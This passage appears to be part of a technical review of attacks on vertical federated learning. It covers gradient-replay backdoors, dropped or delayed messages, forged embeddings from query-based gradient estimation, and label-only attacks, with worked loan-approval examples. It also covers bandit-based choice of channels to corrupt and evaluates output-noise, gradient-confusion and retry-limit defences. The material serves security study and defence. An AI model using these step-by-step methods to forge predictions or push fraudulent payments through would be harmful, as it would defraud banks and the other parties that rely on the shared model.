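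A simpler option is to replay a gradient. In *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020), an insider tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the finished model give the attacker's answer. The insider records the gradient it receives for a sample of the target class, then uses it, scaled up or down, to train its bottom model on poisoned samples. An attacker on the channel could substitute the recorded gradient in transit.

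This may fail because the server still trains on the true labels, so the top model can learn to connect the poisoned embeddings with those labels. The insider avoids this by uploading random vectors for the poisoned samples during training, so a channel attacker would have to alter traffic in both directions. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) adds that the method depends heavily on which target sample the attacker picks and ignores the effect of the other parties' features.

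### Dropping messages

An attacker who cannot read or alter encrypted traffic can still block it. Severi and colleagues tested how much damage this does in horizontal federated learning, where the server averages model updates from the clients that respond. Their attacker tries to make the model fail on one class while still working on the others.

In the main text experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort DBPedia encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, with ten clients taking part in each round. Only 15 clients held articles from the target category. Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker also held the current global model, because anyone can join such a system as a client. For 30 rounds it measured how much each update reduced the model's loss on the target class,

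L_t = ℓ(f_(t−1), D*) − ℓ(f_t, D*)

where f_t is the global model after round t and D* is a sample of target-class data. It credited the improvement to every client in that round, averaged the credits, and from then on dropped all updates from the highest scorers.

With encrypted traffic and 15 clients holding the target class, the final accuracy on that class was:

| Dataset and choice of clients | None dropped | 5 dropped | 10 dropped | 15 dropped |
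|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, highest scorers | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), highest scorers | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| EMNIST (digits), highest scorers | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| DBPedia, random clients | 53% | 54% | 47% | 45% |

Accuracy over all classes fell by only about 1% on average, so the damage would be easy to miss. The fall from 87% to 17% that Severi and colleagues highlight was for a different target class, with unencrypted traffic. With encryption, accuracy on that class fell to 22%.

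Encryption would not stop an attacker from dropping messages in VFL either, but the attack would lose most of its subtlety. The attacker could not compute the loss in the formula, because no VFL participant receives the whole model. The server also needs an embedding from every client, so blocking one link stops the prediction instead of quietly biasing it. Severi and colleagues' remedy of selecting the most useful clients more often raised accuracy on the class in the last example from 22% to 97%, but it does not carry over to VFL, where the server has no spare clients to choose from.

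Dropping a message is more useful to the attacker if the system continues without it. Liu and colleagues' survey of VFL describes a "missing-feature attack", in which a party's output fails to arrive, as it might on an unstable network. Suppose the server fills the gap with zeros, and an applicant has a bank embedding of (1.0, 0.5) and a finance embedding of (−0.6, −0.5). With both messages, the total is −0.6 and the model refuses the loan. Without the finance company's message, the total is 1.1 and "approve" gets 0.75. The attacker doesn't have to read the message, and needs to know only that it is unfavourable and when it will be sent.

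Time limits could create the same opening. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* gives the example of a bank that must approve or decline a card payment within a time limit, using data from a payment company. If the bank approves payments when that data arrives too late, an attacker could get a fraudulent payment through by delaying one message.

An attacker can also drop a few messages to disguise repeated queries, because its resubmissions then look like the result of a bad connection.

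## Altering embeddings without knowing the server's model

An attacker with no suitable recording has to compute a forged embedding. Yao and colleagues' method does this through repeated queries, given a fixed set of corrupted channels. Choosing which channels to corrupt is a separate problem.

### What the attacker minimises

Let h_a be the honest embeddings on the corrupted channels, h_b the embeddings on all the others, and η the change the attacker adds. For a targeted attack with label y_v, Yao and colleagues look for the η that solves

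minimise L(η) = ℓ(f_0([h_a + η, h_b]), y_v), subject to ‖η‖_∞ ≤ β(ub − lb)

The loss ℓ is small when the server gives y_v a high probability. One choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the label it wants to avoid.

The channel attacker cannot calculate the gradient of L directly to use in gradient descent, because that requires the parameters of f_0 and the embeddings h_b, and it has neither. It can still learn the value of L for any η it tries, because it reads p from the reply and computes the loss itself.

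A simple way to estimate a gradient from such values is to change one number in the embedding at a time. The insider in Qiu and colleagues' attack raises and lowers each number slightly and compares the two outputs. This takes two queries per number, or 1,024 queries for one gradient of a 512-number embedding. Changing a single number may barely affect the output, so Qiu and colleagues scale up any estimate that is too small.

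### Estimating the gradient from random changes

Yao and colleagues use a natural evolution strategy (NES), which changes all the numbers at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES against image classifiers and reported that it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

The method replaces L(η) with its average over a small cloud of random points around η:

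J(η) = E[L(η + σδ)], with δ drawn from N(0, I)

Here δ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the size of the cloud. Write θ = η + σδ for a point in the cloud and π(θ) for its probability density, which is proportional to exp(−‖θ − η‖²/2σ²). J is then the integral of L(θ)π(θ). Moving η shifts the density but leaves the function L as it was, so only π needs differentiating:

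∇J = ∫ L(θ) ∇π(θ) dθ = E[L(θ) ∇ln π(θ)]

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π∇ln π. For this density, ∇ln π is (θ − η)/σ², which equals δ/σ. Putting that in and averaging over n samples gives the estimate

∇L(η) ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ_j δ_j L(η + σδ_j)

The attacker therefore multiplies each noise vector by the loss it produced, adds the results and divides by σn, none of which requires knowing f_0.

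The attacker draws half of the noise vectors at random and uses their negatives for the other half. Each pair then contributes δ · (L(η + σδ) − L(η − σδ)), so the part of the loss that both probes share cancels out.

### Two probes on one applicant

Suppose the attacker controls the finance company's link, which carries the embedding (h₁, h₂) = (0.2, 0.8) for a new applicant. The server's score is s = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.3 = −0.1, where the 0.3 comes from the bank's embedding. The approval probability is therefore 0.475, and the server rejects the application. The embedding's range is 0.6, so with β = 0.3 the attacker may change each number by up to 0.18.

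The attacker sets σ = 0.1 and probes with the pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are round numbers standing in for random draws:

| Upload | Score s | Probability of "approve" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), honest | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.744 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.913 |

The estimated gradient is

(1/(0.1 × 2)) · [0.598 · (1, −1) + 0.913 · (−1, 1)] ≈ (−1.57, 1.57)

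To lower the loss, the attacker moves the opposite way, raising the first number and lowering the second. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step would be about (0.31, −0.31), but the budget limits it to (0.18, −0.18). The next upload is (0.38, 0.62), which changes the score to 0.44 and gives "approve" a probability of 0.608. The attack has taken four queries, including the honest one.

The true gradient is about (−1.05, 0.52), so the estimate has the right signs but the wrong proportions. The attacker averages over many pairs because one pair measures the slope only along its own line. A pair along (1, 2), for example, would have shown no change, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. A single unpaired probe can give an estimate that points the wrong way. From the upload (0.3, 0.7) alone, the formula gives (5.98, −5.98), which leads away from approval even though that probe had improved the result.

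### The full loop and its cost

For each sample, Yao and colleagues' algorithm starts from η = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Clamp η, which means pulling any number that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Upload h_a + η and stop if the server returns the wanted outcome.
2. Otherwise, draw n/2 noise vectors, add their opposites, clamp the resulting perturbations, submit all n and compute the estimate Ĝ.
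3. Replace η with η − lr · Ĝ, where lr is the learning rate, and go back to step 1.

The loop ends without success when the queries run out. Yao and colleagues give the maximum number of updates as Q/n, rounded down, but a full pass uses n + 1 queries because step 1 also needs one. With n = 100, 2,000 queries allow 19 complete passes, not 20. An attacker could save some queries by checking every reply for success. The algorithm as written checks only in step 1, even though the first probe in the example had already turned the refusal into an approval.

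A larger n makes each estimated direction more accurate but allows fewer updates. If the loss is roughly linear near η, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/m) for m pairs and an embedding of d numbers. With 512 numbers and 50 pairs, the cosine is about 0.3, so a step along the estimate lowers the loss about 30% as much as an equally long step in the best direction. These reductions can still accumulate over 19 steps.

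Attacks on images show how much the vector's length matters. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, whose input has well over 100,000 numbers. They also limited the change to each pixel to 0.05. An attacker on a VFL channel alters far fewer numbers and, at β = 0.3, has a much looser limit.

### How the budgets and the model affect success

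Yao and colleagues tested the method and their procedure for choosing channels together on six datasets, and reached success rates of 38% to 99% for targeted attacks. They studied the two budgets on FashionMNIST, with each picture cut into seven strips held by seven clients. The attacker controlled two channels and tried to make the model classify pictures as one fixed class of clothing.

Success generally rose with both Q and β, but raising β above 0.3 made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues do not explain the plateau. The five honest strips may limit what two forged ones can achieve, no matter how much the forged ones are changed, or the attacker may run out of queries before it can take advantage of a higher β. Either way, a detector that caught only changes above 0.3 would have done little to stop this attack.

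A separate test measured the average number of queries needed to succeed on half of the samples. It used two tabular datasets, Credit and Real-sim, and three versions of the server's model for Real-sim. The standard version had three layers, with dropout after the first. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. The second version had three more layers, and the third had those plus another dropout layer.

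Yao and colleagues expected the attack to need more queries against the deeper model, but it needed fewer than against the standard one. Adding the second dropout layer raised the number. They suggest that extra layers change which features the model learns, while dropout spreads the model's reliance across more of them. This fits the idea that an attack is easier when a few inputs dominate the result. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one dataset and three networks, with β set at 0.8, far above the default. The attack also needed fewer queries on Credit, the simpler dataset, than on Real-sim.

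### If the server returns only a label

Hiding the probabilities, as Tan and colleagues' system does, makes the gradient estimate fail. The general reason, given in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), is that a label typically changes only near the decision boundary, so an attacker has to confine its search to that narrow region.

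Label-only attacks therefore tend to work backwards. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually start from an input that already gets the wrong label, however different it is from the original. They then move it towards the original until it reaches the boundary, and from there look for a direction that needs a smaller change.

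On a VFL channel, the attacker could start from a recorded embedding. Suppose the attacker has recorded (0.9, 0.2) from an approved customer. Substituting it for the applicant's honest embedding, (0.2, 0.8), gets the applicant approved but changes the numbers by 0.7 and 0.6. The halfway point, (0.55, 0.5), is also approved. So is (0.375, 0.65), a quarter of the way from the honest embedding, which changes the numbers by only 0.175 and 0.15, within the limit of 0.18. The attacker has used three queries and no probabilities. Real cases would be harder, because this applicant was close to the threshold and the invented model is linear, but hiding the probabilities does not rule out the attack.

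The difficulty of attacking a model that returns only labels depends on the method. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries for their targeted attack in this setting. They estimated a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target label appeared. The method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues needs far fewer queries. It fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 55% of ImageNet pictures within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. On four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, with an average of about 20 queries per success. These attacks were untargeted, which are easier, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. However, an untargeted attack is enough against a model that can only approve or refuse.

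The low query counts may not carry over to embeddings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues choose their starting direction from the picture's frequency statistics and then change blocks of neighbouring pixels together, but the numbers in a bank's embedding have no comparable arrangement. HSJA, an older method that estimates the direction of the boundary from random samples, may be a better guide. In the same tests it succeeded on only 20.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries, though it would presumably do better on a vector of a few hundred numbers. Direct evidence from VFL is missing, because Yao and colleagues tested only full probabilities and Tan and colleagues' attacker is an insider.

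### If the server rounds or distorts its probabilities

Rounding hides only small differences between the server's outputs. If the server in the example rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.5 for both probes at σ = 0.01, but still returns 0.5 and 0.4 for the pair at σ = 0.1. The attacker can therefore probe more widely and get a coarser estimate. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, also found that rounding did not work well as a defence.

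They recommend adding random noise to the output instead. By their calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the number of queries needed against a CIFAR-10 classifier by about 5,000. But that figure assumes very small probes, which change the target's probability by only 0.0002 on average. The two probes in the worked example change it by 0.15, so noise of 0.01 would have little effect. A VFL attacker with short embeddings and a large β may be much closer to the worked example.

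A server can also return probabilities that systematically mislead an attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the predicted label but adjusts the other probabilities so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one. This requires the model's derivatives with respect to its input, which a VFL server could compute because it holds the top model and receives every embedding.

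On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, this defence cut the success rate of a gradient-estimating attack from 98% to 28%, and that of a random-search attack from 99% to 31%. Javeri and colleagues also tried two versions of the random-search attack adapted to such defences. On ImageNet, neither succeeded more than 30% of the time. None of these tests used a model with two classes. With two classes, the probabilities must add up to one, so the server can adjust only a single number and the method would have much less room to mislead an attacker.

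Earlier defences of this type fared worse once attackers adapted. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested AAA, a scheme that bends the relationship between the true loss and the loss an attacker observes. With the stronger version of AAA, one ImageNet model classified 61.7% of images correctly under an ordinary attack, but only 41.5% when the attacker alternated between lowering and raising the observed loss. Fu and colleagues' own defence breaks the relationship into many short, disconnected pieces, so that the attacker can rely on neither direction. With this defence, the same model's accuracy never fell below 66.3% under the four tactics they tried, compared with 3.1% for the undefended model under the ordinary attack.

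The drawback is that honest users also receive distorted probabilities. In the loan example, the model assigns refusal a probability of 0.525, but with the settings from Fu and colleagues' experiments, the server would report about 0.87. The difference would matter to a bank that uses the probability to set an interest rate, though not to one that only needs the decision.

All of these schemes leave the label correct, so an attacker can ignore the probabilities and use the label alone. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks. If nobody needs the probabilities, it is therefore better not to send them.

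### If the server limits its answers

A limit on retries hinders every method that relies on trial and error. A limit of ten, which is enough to replace lost uploads, would allow the attacker the honest query, four pairs of probes and one final attempt. For an embedding of 512 numbers, four pairs give a cosine of about 0.09, which is little better than guessing. One pair was enough in the two-number example, so a retry limit protects long embeddings much better than short ones.

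Counting attempts is also easier in VFL than elsewhere. The operator of an online image classifier has to guess which queries belong to the same attack. One defence, Blacklight, does this by comparing image fingerprints to find near-duplicates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues evaded it completely by adding random noise to their queries, and still succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. Adding noise should not work against a VFL server that counts requests by sample ID, because changing the embedding doesn't change the ID.

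In the strictest version, the server answers only the first upload for each sample, so the attacker must get the forgery right the first time. It can replay a recording, or it can learn about the model from other people's predictions, which a channel attacker can collect by listening. In the worked example, the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal 2h₁ − h₂ plus whatever the bank's data contributes. An attacker that has recorded h₁, h₂ and p for several hundred customers could fit the log-odds as a linear function of h₁ and h₂ and recover weights close to 2 and −1, provided that the bank's contribution is uncorrelated with the finance company's numbers. It could then upload (0.38, 0.62) on the first attempt.

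Real top models are not linear, so the attacker would have to train a substitute network. Attacks computed on a substitute do not always work on the original, and Ilyas and colleagues note that targeted attacks are especially likely to fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that guidance from substitutes becomes much less useful when the two networks' architectures or data differ. The substitute would also lack the embeddings from the honest channels, unless the attacker controlled every link.

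*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* shows that an insider's attack on VFL can work even if it is prepared entirely before any prediction takes place. The insider trains a substitute top model on its own labelled data and computes fixed noise patterns. The substitute only has to capture the decision boundary roughly. A channel attacker has no labelled data, but it might be able to use overheard predictions instead.

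An attacker that was already listening during training would have better information, because it could record the gradients that the server sent to the clients. In the linear example, every gradient lies along the line (2, −1), so a single recorded gradient and the customer's label would reveal which way to move the embedding. For a real network, the attacker could average gradients from late in training over many customers. Yao and colleagues' attacker does not have these gradients, and their experiments do not cover this case.

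## Which channels to corrupt, and how many the attack needs

An attacker that can control only some of the links has to choose which ones before it can forge anything. With M channels and a corruption budget of C, the number of possible corruption patterns is

N = M! / (C! · (M − C)!)

Two channels out of seven give 21 patterns, and three out of 28 give 3,276.

The choice of channel matters because the top model's output depends on some embeddings more than others. In the first loan example, the total was −0.1, the bank's two numbers had weights of 1.5 and −0.8, and the finance company's had weights of 2.0 and 1.0. Suppose the attacker may change each number by up to 0.04. It can raise the total by at most 0.04 × (1.5 + 0.8) = 0.092 on the bank's link, so the server still refuses the loan. If it corrupts the finance company's link instead, it can raise the total by 0.04 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.12,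 and the server approves the loan.

Yao and colleagues found a significant gap between the best and the weaker patterns in every attack they ran. Judging by the scales of their charts, success rates for two channels out of seven on FashionMNIST, with β = 0.15, lie between about 26% and 40%. For two out of 16, they lie between about 10% and 90%.

### One lever for each set of channels

The attacker doesn't know which pattern is best and can find out only by attacking. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that the name comes from a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own unknown average. Pulling an unfamiliar arm tells the gambler more about it, but uses a pull that could have gone to the arm that has paid best so far.

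In the attack, each arm is a corruption pattern, a pull is one round of attacks on a batch of samples, and the reward is the attack success rate (ASR) for that batch. The ASR varies even for the same pattern, because every batch contains different samples and the gradient estimate uses random noise.

The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the total payout it loses by not using the best arm every time:

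E[R(T)] = Σ_k Δ_k · E[n_k(T)]

Here T is the number of rounds, n_k(T) is the number of those rounds that use pattern k, and Δ_k is how far pattern k's average ASR falls below the best pattern's. If the best pattern averages 40% and pattern k averages 30%, using pattern k for ten rounds adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the regret.

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson introduced in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials, is one of the oldest strategies. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes a version for arms that either succeed or fail. An arm with S successes and F failures gets the probability distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which represents what the player knows about its success rate. In each round, the player draws one random number from every arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few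 pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is pulled again. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the player pulls the best arm in most rounds.

An ASR can take any value between 0 and 1, so Yao and colleagues use normal distributions instead. The distribution for pattern k has mean μ̂_k, the pattern's average ASR so far, and variance 1/(n_k + 1), where n_k is the number of rounds that have used the pattern.

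### How E-TS narrows the choice

Plain Thompson sampling never rules out a pattern, which is inefficient when there are thousands of them. Yao and colleagues therefore propose Thompson sampling with empirical maximum reward (E-TS), which sets aside patterns that look unlikely to be the best.

For this it needs one more number per pattern, the empirical maximum reward φ̂_k. Despite its name, φ̂_k is the average of the pattern's running maximum ASR, not the highest ASR seen. If a pattern's results are 30%, 50% and 40%, its running maxima are 30%, 50% and 50%, so φ̂_k is 43.3%, while the plain average is 40%.

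The algorithm works as follows:

1. For the first t₀ rounds, the warm-up, the attacker uses plain Thompson sampling on all N patterns.
2. In each later round t, it looks at the patterns with at least (t − 1)/N rounds so far, which is an equal share. The one with the highest average is the empirical best arm.
3. It forms the competitive set, which contains every pattern whose φ̂_k is at least as high as the empirical best arm's average.
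4. It draws a random number for each pattern in this set, attacks the next batch with the pattern that has the highest draw, and updates that pattern's numbers.

The set always includes the empirical best arm, because an average of running maxima cannot be lower than the plain average. A pattern outside the set gets no new results, so its φ̂_k stays fixed, and it can return only if the empirical best arm's average falls to φ̂_k. A pattern that the warm-up missed has φ̂_k = 0, so it has almost no chance of returning.

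### Three patterns with invented results

Suppose there are three clients and the attacker can corrupt two channels at a time. The three patterns have true average success rates of 25%, 48% and 58%, which the attacker doesn't know. After a warm-up of six rounds, its records look like this (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Corrupted channels | True average | Warm-up results | Average so far | φ̂ |
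|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 25% | 20%, 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 3 | 48% | 60%, 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 and 3 | 58% | 55%, 35% | 45% | 55% |

In round 7, a pattern must have been used in at least (7 − 1)/3 = 2 earlier rounds to qualify as the empirical best arm. All three patterns qualify, and channels 1 and 3 have the highest average, 50%. The pattern of channels 1 and 2 drops out of the competitive set because its φ̂ is only 25%. The random draws are 0.41 for channels 1 and 3 and 0.72 for channels 2 and 3, so the attacker corrupts channels 2 and 3. The attack succeeds on 63% of the batch, which raises that pattern's average to 51%.

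In round 8 the requirement is 7/3 rounds. Only the pair of channels 2 and 3 meets it, so that pair becomes the empirical best arm, with an average of 51%. Channels 1 and 3 stay in the set because their φ̂ of 60% is higher than that, and they get the higher draw. The attack succeeds on 38% of the batch, which lowers the average for channels 1 and 3 to 46%. In round 9 channels 2 and 3 get the higher draw again. The attack succeeds on 59% of the batch, which raises their average to 53% and moves the attacker towards the right pattern.

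If the two warm-up results for channels 2 and 3 had come in the opposite order, 35% and then 55%, their average would still have been 45%, but φ̂ would also have been 45%, because each result would have been the running maximum when it arrived. The pattern would then have missed the 50% cutoff in round 7. The attacker would have used channels 1 and 3 from then on, and since their true average is 48%, it might never have tried the best pattern again.

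After two trials, E-TS makes no allowance for bad luck in any pattern whose second result was better than its first. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites an early result that a strategy must try every arm infinitely often to maximise the long-run average reward. E-TS gives up this continued exploration in return for speed.

### The regret bound

Yao and colleagues state that the expected regret of E-TS is at most

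D · O(log T) + (N − D) · O(1)

D is the number of competitive patterns. A pattern is competitive if its running maximum, averaged over all T rounds, should at least equal the best pattern's average ASR. Regret from competitive patterns grows with log T, while regret from the others stops growing. Yao and colleagues' conference slides give the regret of plain Thompson sampling as N · O(log T), so the improvement seems large if only five of 21 patterns are competitive.

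It is smaller than it looks, because D can grow with T. A running maximum can only go up, so a pattern that is not competitive over 100 rounds may be competitive over 10,000. The proof also assumes that the attacker tries every pattern at least twice during the warm-up, which takes a very large number of rounds when N is large.

"O(1)" here means only that a term does not depend on T. In the appendix, the bound on how often the attacker uses a single non-competitive pattern includes the term 4N/Δ_k². With 21 patterns and a gap of ten percentage points, this term is 4 × 21/0.01 = 8,400 rounds, while the whole FashionMNIST test lasted 750. With 3,276 patterns and the same gap, it is about 1.3 million rounds.

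The proof that the attacker rarely neglects the best pattern also has a gap. Yao and colleagues use an inequality that holds only if a quantity δ is at most (N − 1)/N, which is less than 1. Their own formula for δ always gives more than 2(N − 1), or more than 40 for 21 patterns. The inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the reversed warm-up results above show how the attacker could neglect the best pattern indefinitely, even after trying every pattern twice.

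A lower bound by Lai and Robbins, which Agrawal and Goyal quote, gives another reason for doubt. It shows that any bandit algorithm has a minimum regret that grows with ln T and includes a contribution from every inferior arm. An attacker could avoid some of this regret if it knew beforehand how well each pattern could possibly do, but E-TS has to estimate that from the same few results, so the case for E-TS depends on the experiments.

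### What the search costs

Suppose the attacker tries each pattern twice, on batches of 128 samples, and uses the full budget of 2,000 queries on every sample. For 21 patterns, the cost is

2 × 21 × 128 × 2,000 = 10,752,000 queries

spread over 5,376 samples. For 3,276 patterns it is about 1.68 billion queries on 838,656 samples. At 50 milliseconds per query, one after another, the first search would take about six days and the second more than two and a half years. The attacker could shorten this by attacking the samples in a batch in parallel.

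These are worst cases, because the attack on a sample stops as soon as it succeeds. But failed attacks use almost the whole query budget, so if 40% of attacks succeeded, the other 60% would still need about 6.5 million queries in the smaller search.

Smaller batches would take less computation but make the measured ASR less precise. When a pattern's true success rate is 40%, the standard error is about four percentage points with 128 samples and about nine with 32. With the smaller batch, the attacker would often misrank two patterns whose true success rates differ by five points.

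The search therefore best suits an attacker that wants to change many predictions, because its successes during the search are also useful. An attacker that wants one loan approved would first have to interfere with thousands of other people's applications, so it would do better to guess from the task which client's data matters most.

### Tests on six datasets

Yao and colleagues tested E-TS on six datasets with two corrupted channels and averaged each experiment over ten trials. They split the tables by column, the pictures into strips and the film reviews by sentence. In Caltech-7, each client held a different numerical description of the same picture, such as its textures or edges.

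| Dataset | Clients | Patterns | Batch size | Warm-up rounds | Most queries the warm-up could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7 | 21 | 32 | 50 | 3.2 million |
| Real-sim | 10 | 45 | 512 | 50 | 51.2 million |
| FashionMNIST | 7 | 21 | 128 | 80 | 20.5 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 28 | 32 | 80 | 5.1 million |
| Caltech-7 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 80 | 2.6 million |
| IMDB | 6 | 15 | 64 | 40 | 5.1 million |

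(The main text of the paper gives Credit six clients, but its dataset table gives seven, and one of the pairs in the results includes client 7.)

The baselines were a fixed pattern, either the best one or one picked at random; a new random pattern every round; and plain Thompson sampling. With E-TS, untargeted attacks succeeded 41% to 99% of the time and targeted attacks 38% to 99%. Random picking consistently had a lower success rate than the best pattern. Plain Thompson sampling and E-TS both approached the best pattern's success rate, but E-TS did so faster.

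These success rates are hard to compare across datasets because β varied from 0.05 for IMDB to 0.3 for Credit, Real-sim and Caltech-7. The comparison between methods is more useful, but plain Thompson sampling may be a weak baseline as implemented here. After 300 rounds spread evenly over 21 patterns, each pattern has about 14 results. The formula then gives the random draws a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, while the actual error in an average of 14 batches of 128 is closer to one point. Such wide draws would hide the differences between patterns, so the attacker would still be choosing almost at random. A version with narrower draws might have performed much closer to E-TS.

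In one targeted attack on FashionMNIST that Yao and colleagues followed more closely, the competitive set shrank to a single wrong pattern within the first 40 rounds. Those 40 rounds may be counted from the end of the stated 80-round warm-up, during which the set should have contained all 21 patterns. After about 140 rounds, the attacker settled on clients 1 and 7, the best pair, while plain Thompson sampling was still switching between patterns. The attacker probably recovered because the wrong pattern's average fell as more results came in, until other patterns met the cutoff again.

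If the clients are numbered in order, clients 1 and 7 hold the outermost strips of each picture. The target class was sneakers, which have a different outline from most clothes, so the edges may have been especially informative. An attacker who knew the task might have guessed this and skipped the search.

The recovery depends on a long enough warm-up. With 20 warm-up rounds, one fewer than the number of patterns, E-TS settled on an inferior pattern. But with 200 or 1,000, it lost much of its advantage over plain Thompson sampling. Based on simulations with 100 and 500 patterns, Yao and colleagues recommend a warm-up of between 2N and 5N rounds for N patterns. Their own Real-sim experiment used only 50 rounds for 45 patterns.

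### Systems with more clients

Yao and colleagues also attacked FashionMNIST models with 16 and 28 clients, corrupting two or three channels at a time. With 16 clients, there were 120 possible patterns of two channels and 560 of three. With 28 clients, there were 378 and 3,276. E-TS again did better than plain Thompson sampling and random picking, and its lead over plain Thompson sampling grew with the number of patterns.

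The largest of these tests is hard to interpret. Its chart covers 35 test epochs. If each epoch had 25 rounds, as in the seven-client test, the attacker had 875 rounds, enough to try little more than a quarter of the 3,276 patterns. A warm-up of 2N rounds would have taken 6,552. Either the epochs were much longer or E-TS did well without trying most of the patterns. The latter is possible if many patterns are nearly as good as the best one, since the attacker then needs to find only one of them.

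Patterns that share a channel probably have related success rates, but E-TS does not use this relationship. Judging by the order in which the charts list the fixed patterns, the best pair out of 16 clients was 1 and 7, and the best three were 1, 7 and 8. Out of 28 clients, the best pair was 1 and 18, and the best three were 1, 18 and 28. If good sets usually contain smaller good sets, as they do here, an attacker could find the best pair and then test each possible third channel. With 28 clients, the attacker would compare 378 + 26 = 404 patterns instead of 3,276. A defender should therefore not rely on the number of combinations for protection.

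Yao and colleagues tested 11,440 and 12,870 patterns, which correspond to seven and eight corrupted channels out of 16, only in numerical simulations, with no model and no attack. They cited limited computing power and the short time available during the paper's review. The simulations replaced each ASR with a random number from a normal distribution. One best arm had an average of 1, and the other averages ran from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. E-TS found good arms faster than plain Thompson sampling. But every arm was independent of the others, and more than 100 arms had an average of 0.99, almost as good as the best. The simulations therefore give evidence about the search algorithm but not about whether an attack on a VFL system that large would work.

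### How many channels are enough?

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, controlling more channels always helped. For targeted attacks on FashionMNIST with β = 0.3, success rose as C went from 1 to 7, and E-TS consistently beat random selection. With all seven channels there is only one possible pattern, so the selection method no longer matters. The chart's scale ends at 60%, which suggests that roughly four in ten attacks failed even when the attacker controlled every channel. At that point, the attacker was limited by the permitted size of the changes and the number of queries. Part of the improvement from a higher C may come from β, since each added channel can widen the range that sets the permitted change.

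The average number of queries needed to succeed on half of the samples fell as C rose. Yao and colleagues measured this on Credit and Real-sim with seven clients (C from 1 to 7) and on Real-sim with ten (C from 1 to 10). The chart scales run up to 700 queries for seven clients and 600 for ten, so the averages were well below the limit of 2,000. One channel was therefore enough to reach a 50% success rate on these two datasets, though only with β at 0.8. Both datasets have two classes, which also makes the attacker's task easier.

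These averages leave out the rounds spent finding the right pattern, which rise and then fall as C grows. With ten clients there are ten patterns for C = 1, 252 for C = 5 and one for C = 10. Yao and colleagues used a warm-up of 2N rounds here, which meant 20 rounds for one channel and 504 for five. An attacker that controls about half of the links has the longest search, unless it can guess a good combination.

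The number of channels matters less than what they carry. Qiu and colleagues ran two-party tests in which the insider used queries to compute one forged embedding for a whole class of samples, instead of replaying an old one. The insider's share of the features also mattered in this attack. On two tabular datasets and the film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time once the insider held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the insider needed more than half the features to reach a considerable success rate. On the facial-expression dataset FER, it reached 99% only with 90% of the features. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a few columns of a table can decide the outcome on their own, while a slice of a picture rarely contains a complete object.

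Extra queries only partly make up for holding a small share of the features. With 30% of the features, the same insider succeeded almost every time on one of the tabular datasets after 200 queries. On CIFAR-10, its success rate rose until about 1,000 queries and then levelled off, probably because it held too few features.

The required share also depends on the outcome the attacker wants. In tests where the insider had 30% of each CIFAR-10 picture, and in some cases had also poisoned the training data, it changed "horse" to "deer" 87.23% of the time and "horse" to "automobile" 0.01% of the time. A channel attacker that corrupted the same part of each picture would probably also find similar classes easier to swap, so the risk of a particular outcome can be very different from the average ASR.

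### What happens when more clients join

Adding clients made the attack harder in one study and easier in another. Yao and colleagues needed more queries with ten clients than with seven for the same C. The insider in Qiu and colleagues' tests did better with more parties.

The studies held different things constant. Yao and colleagues divided the features equally, so one channel carried about 14% of them with seven clients but only 10% with ten. Adding clients reduced the attacker's share. Qiu and colleagues fixed the insider's share at 10% and broke up the rest:

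| Parties | Insider | Party with the labels | Each other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 90% | – |
| 3 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

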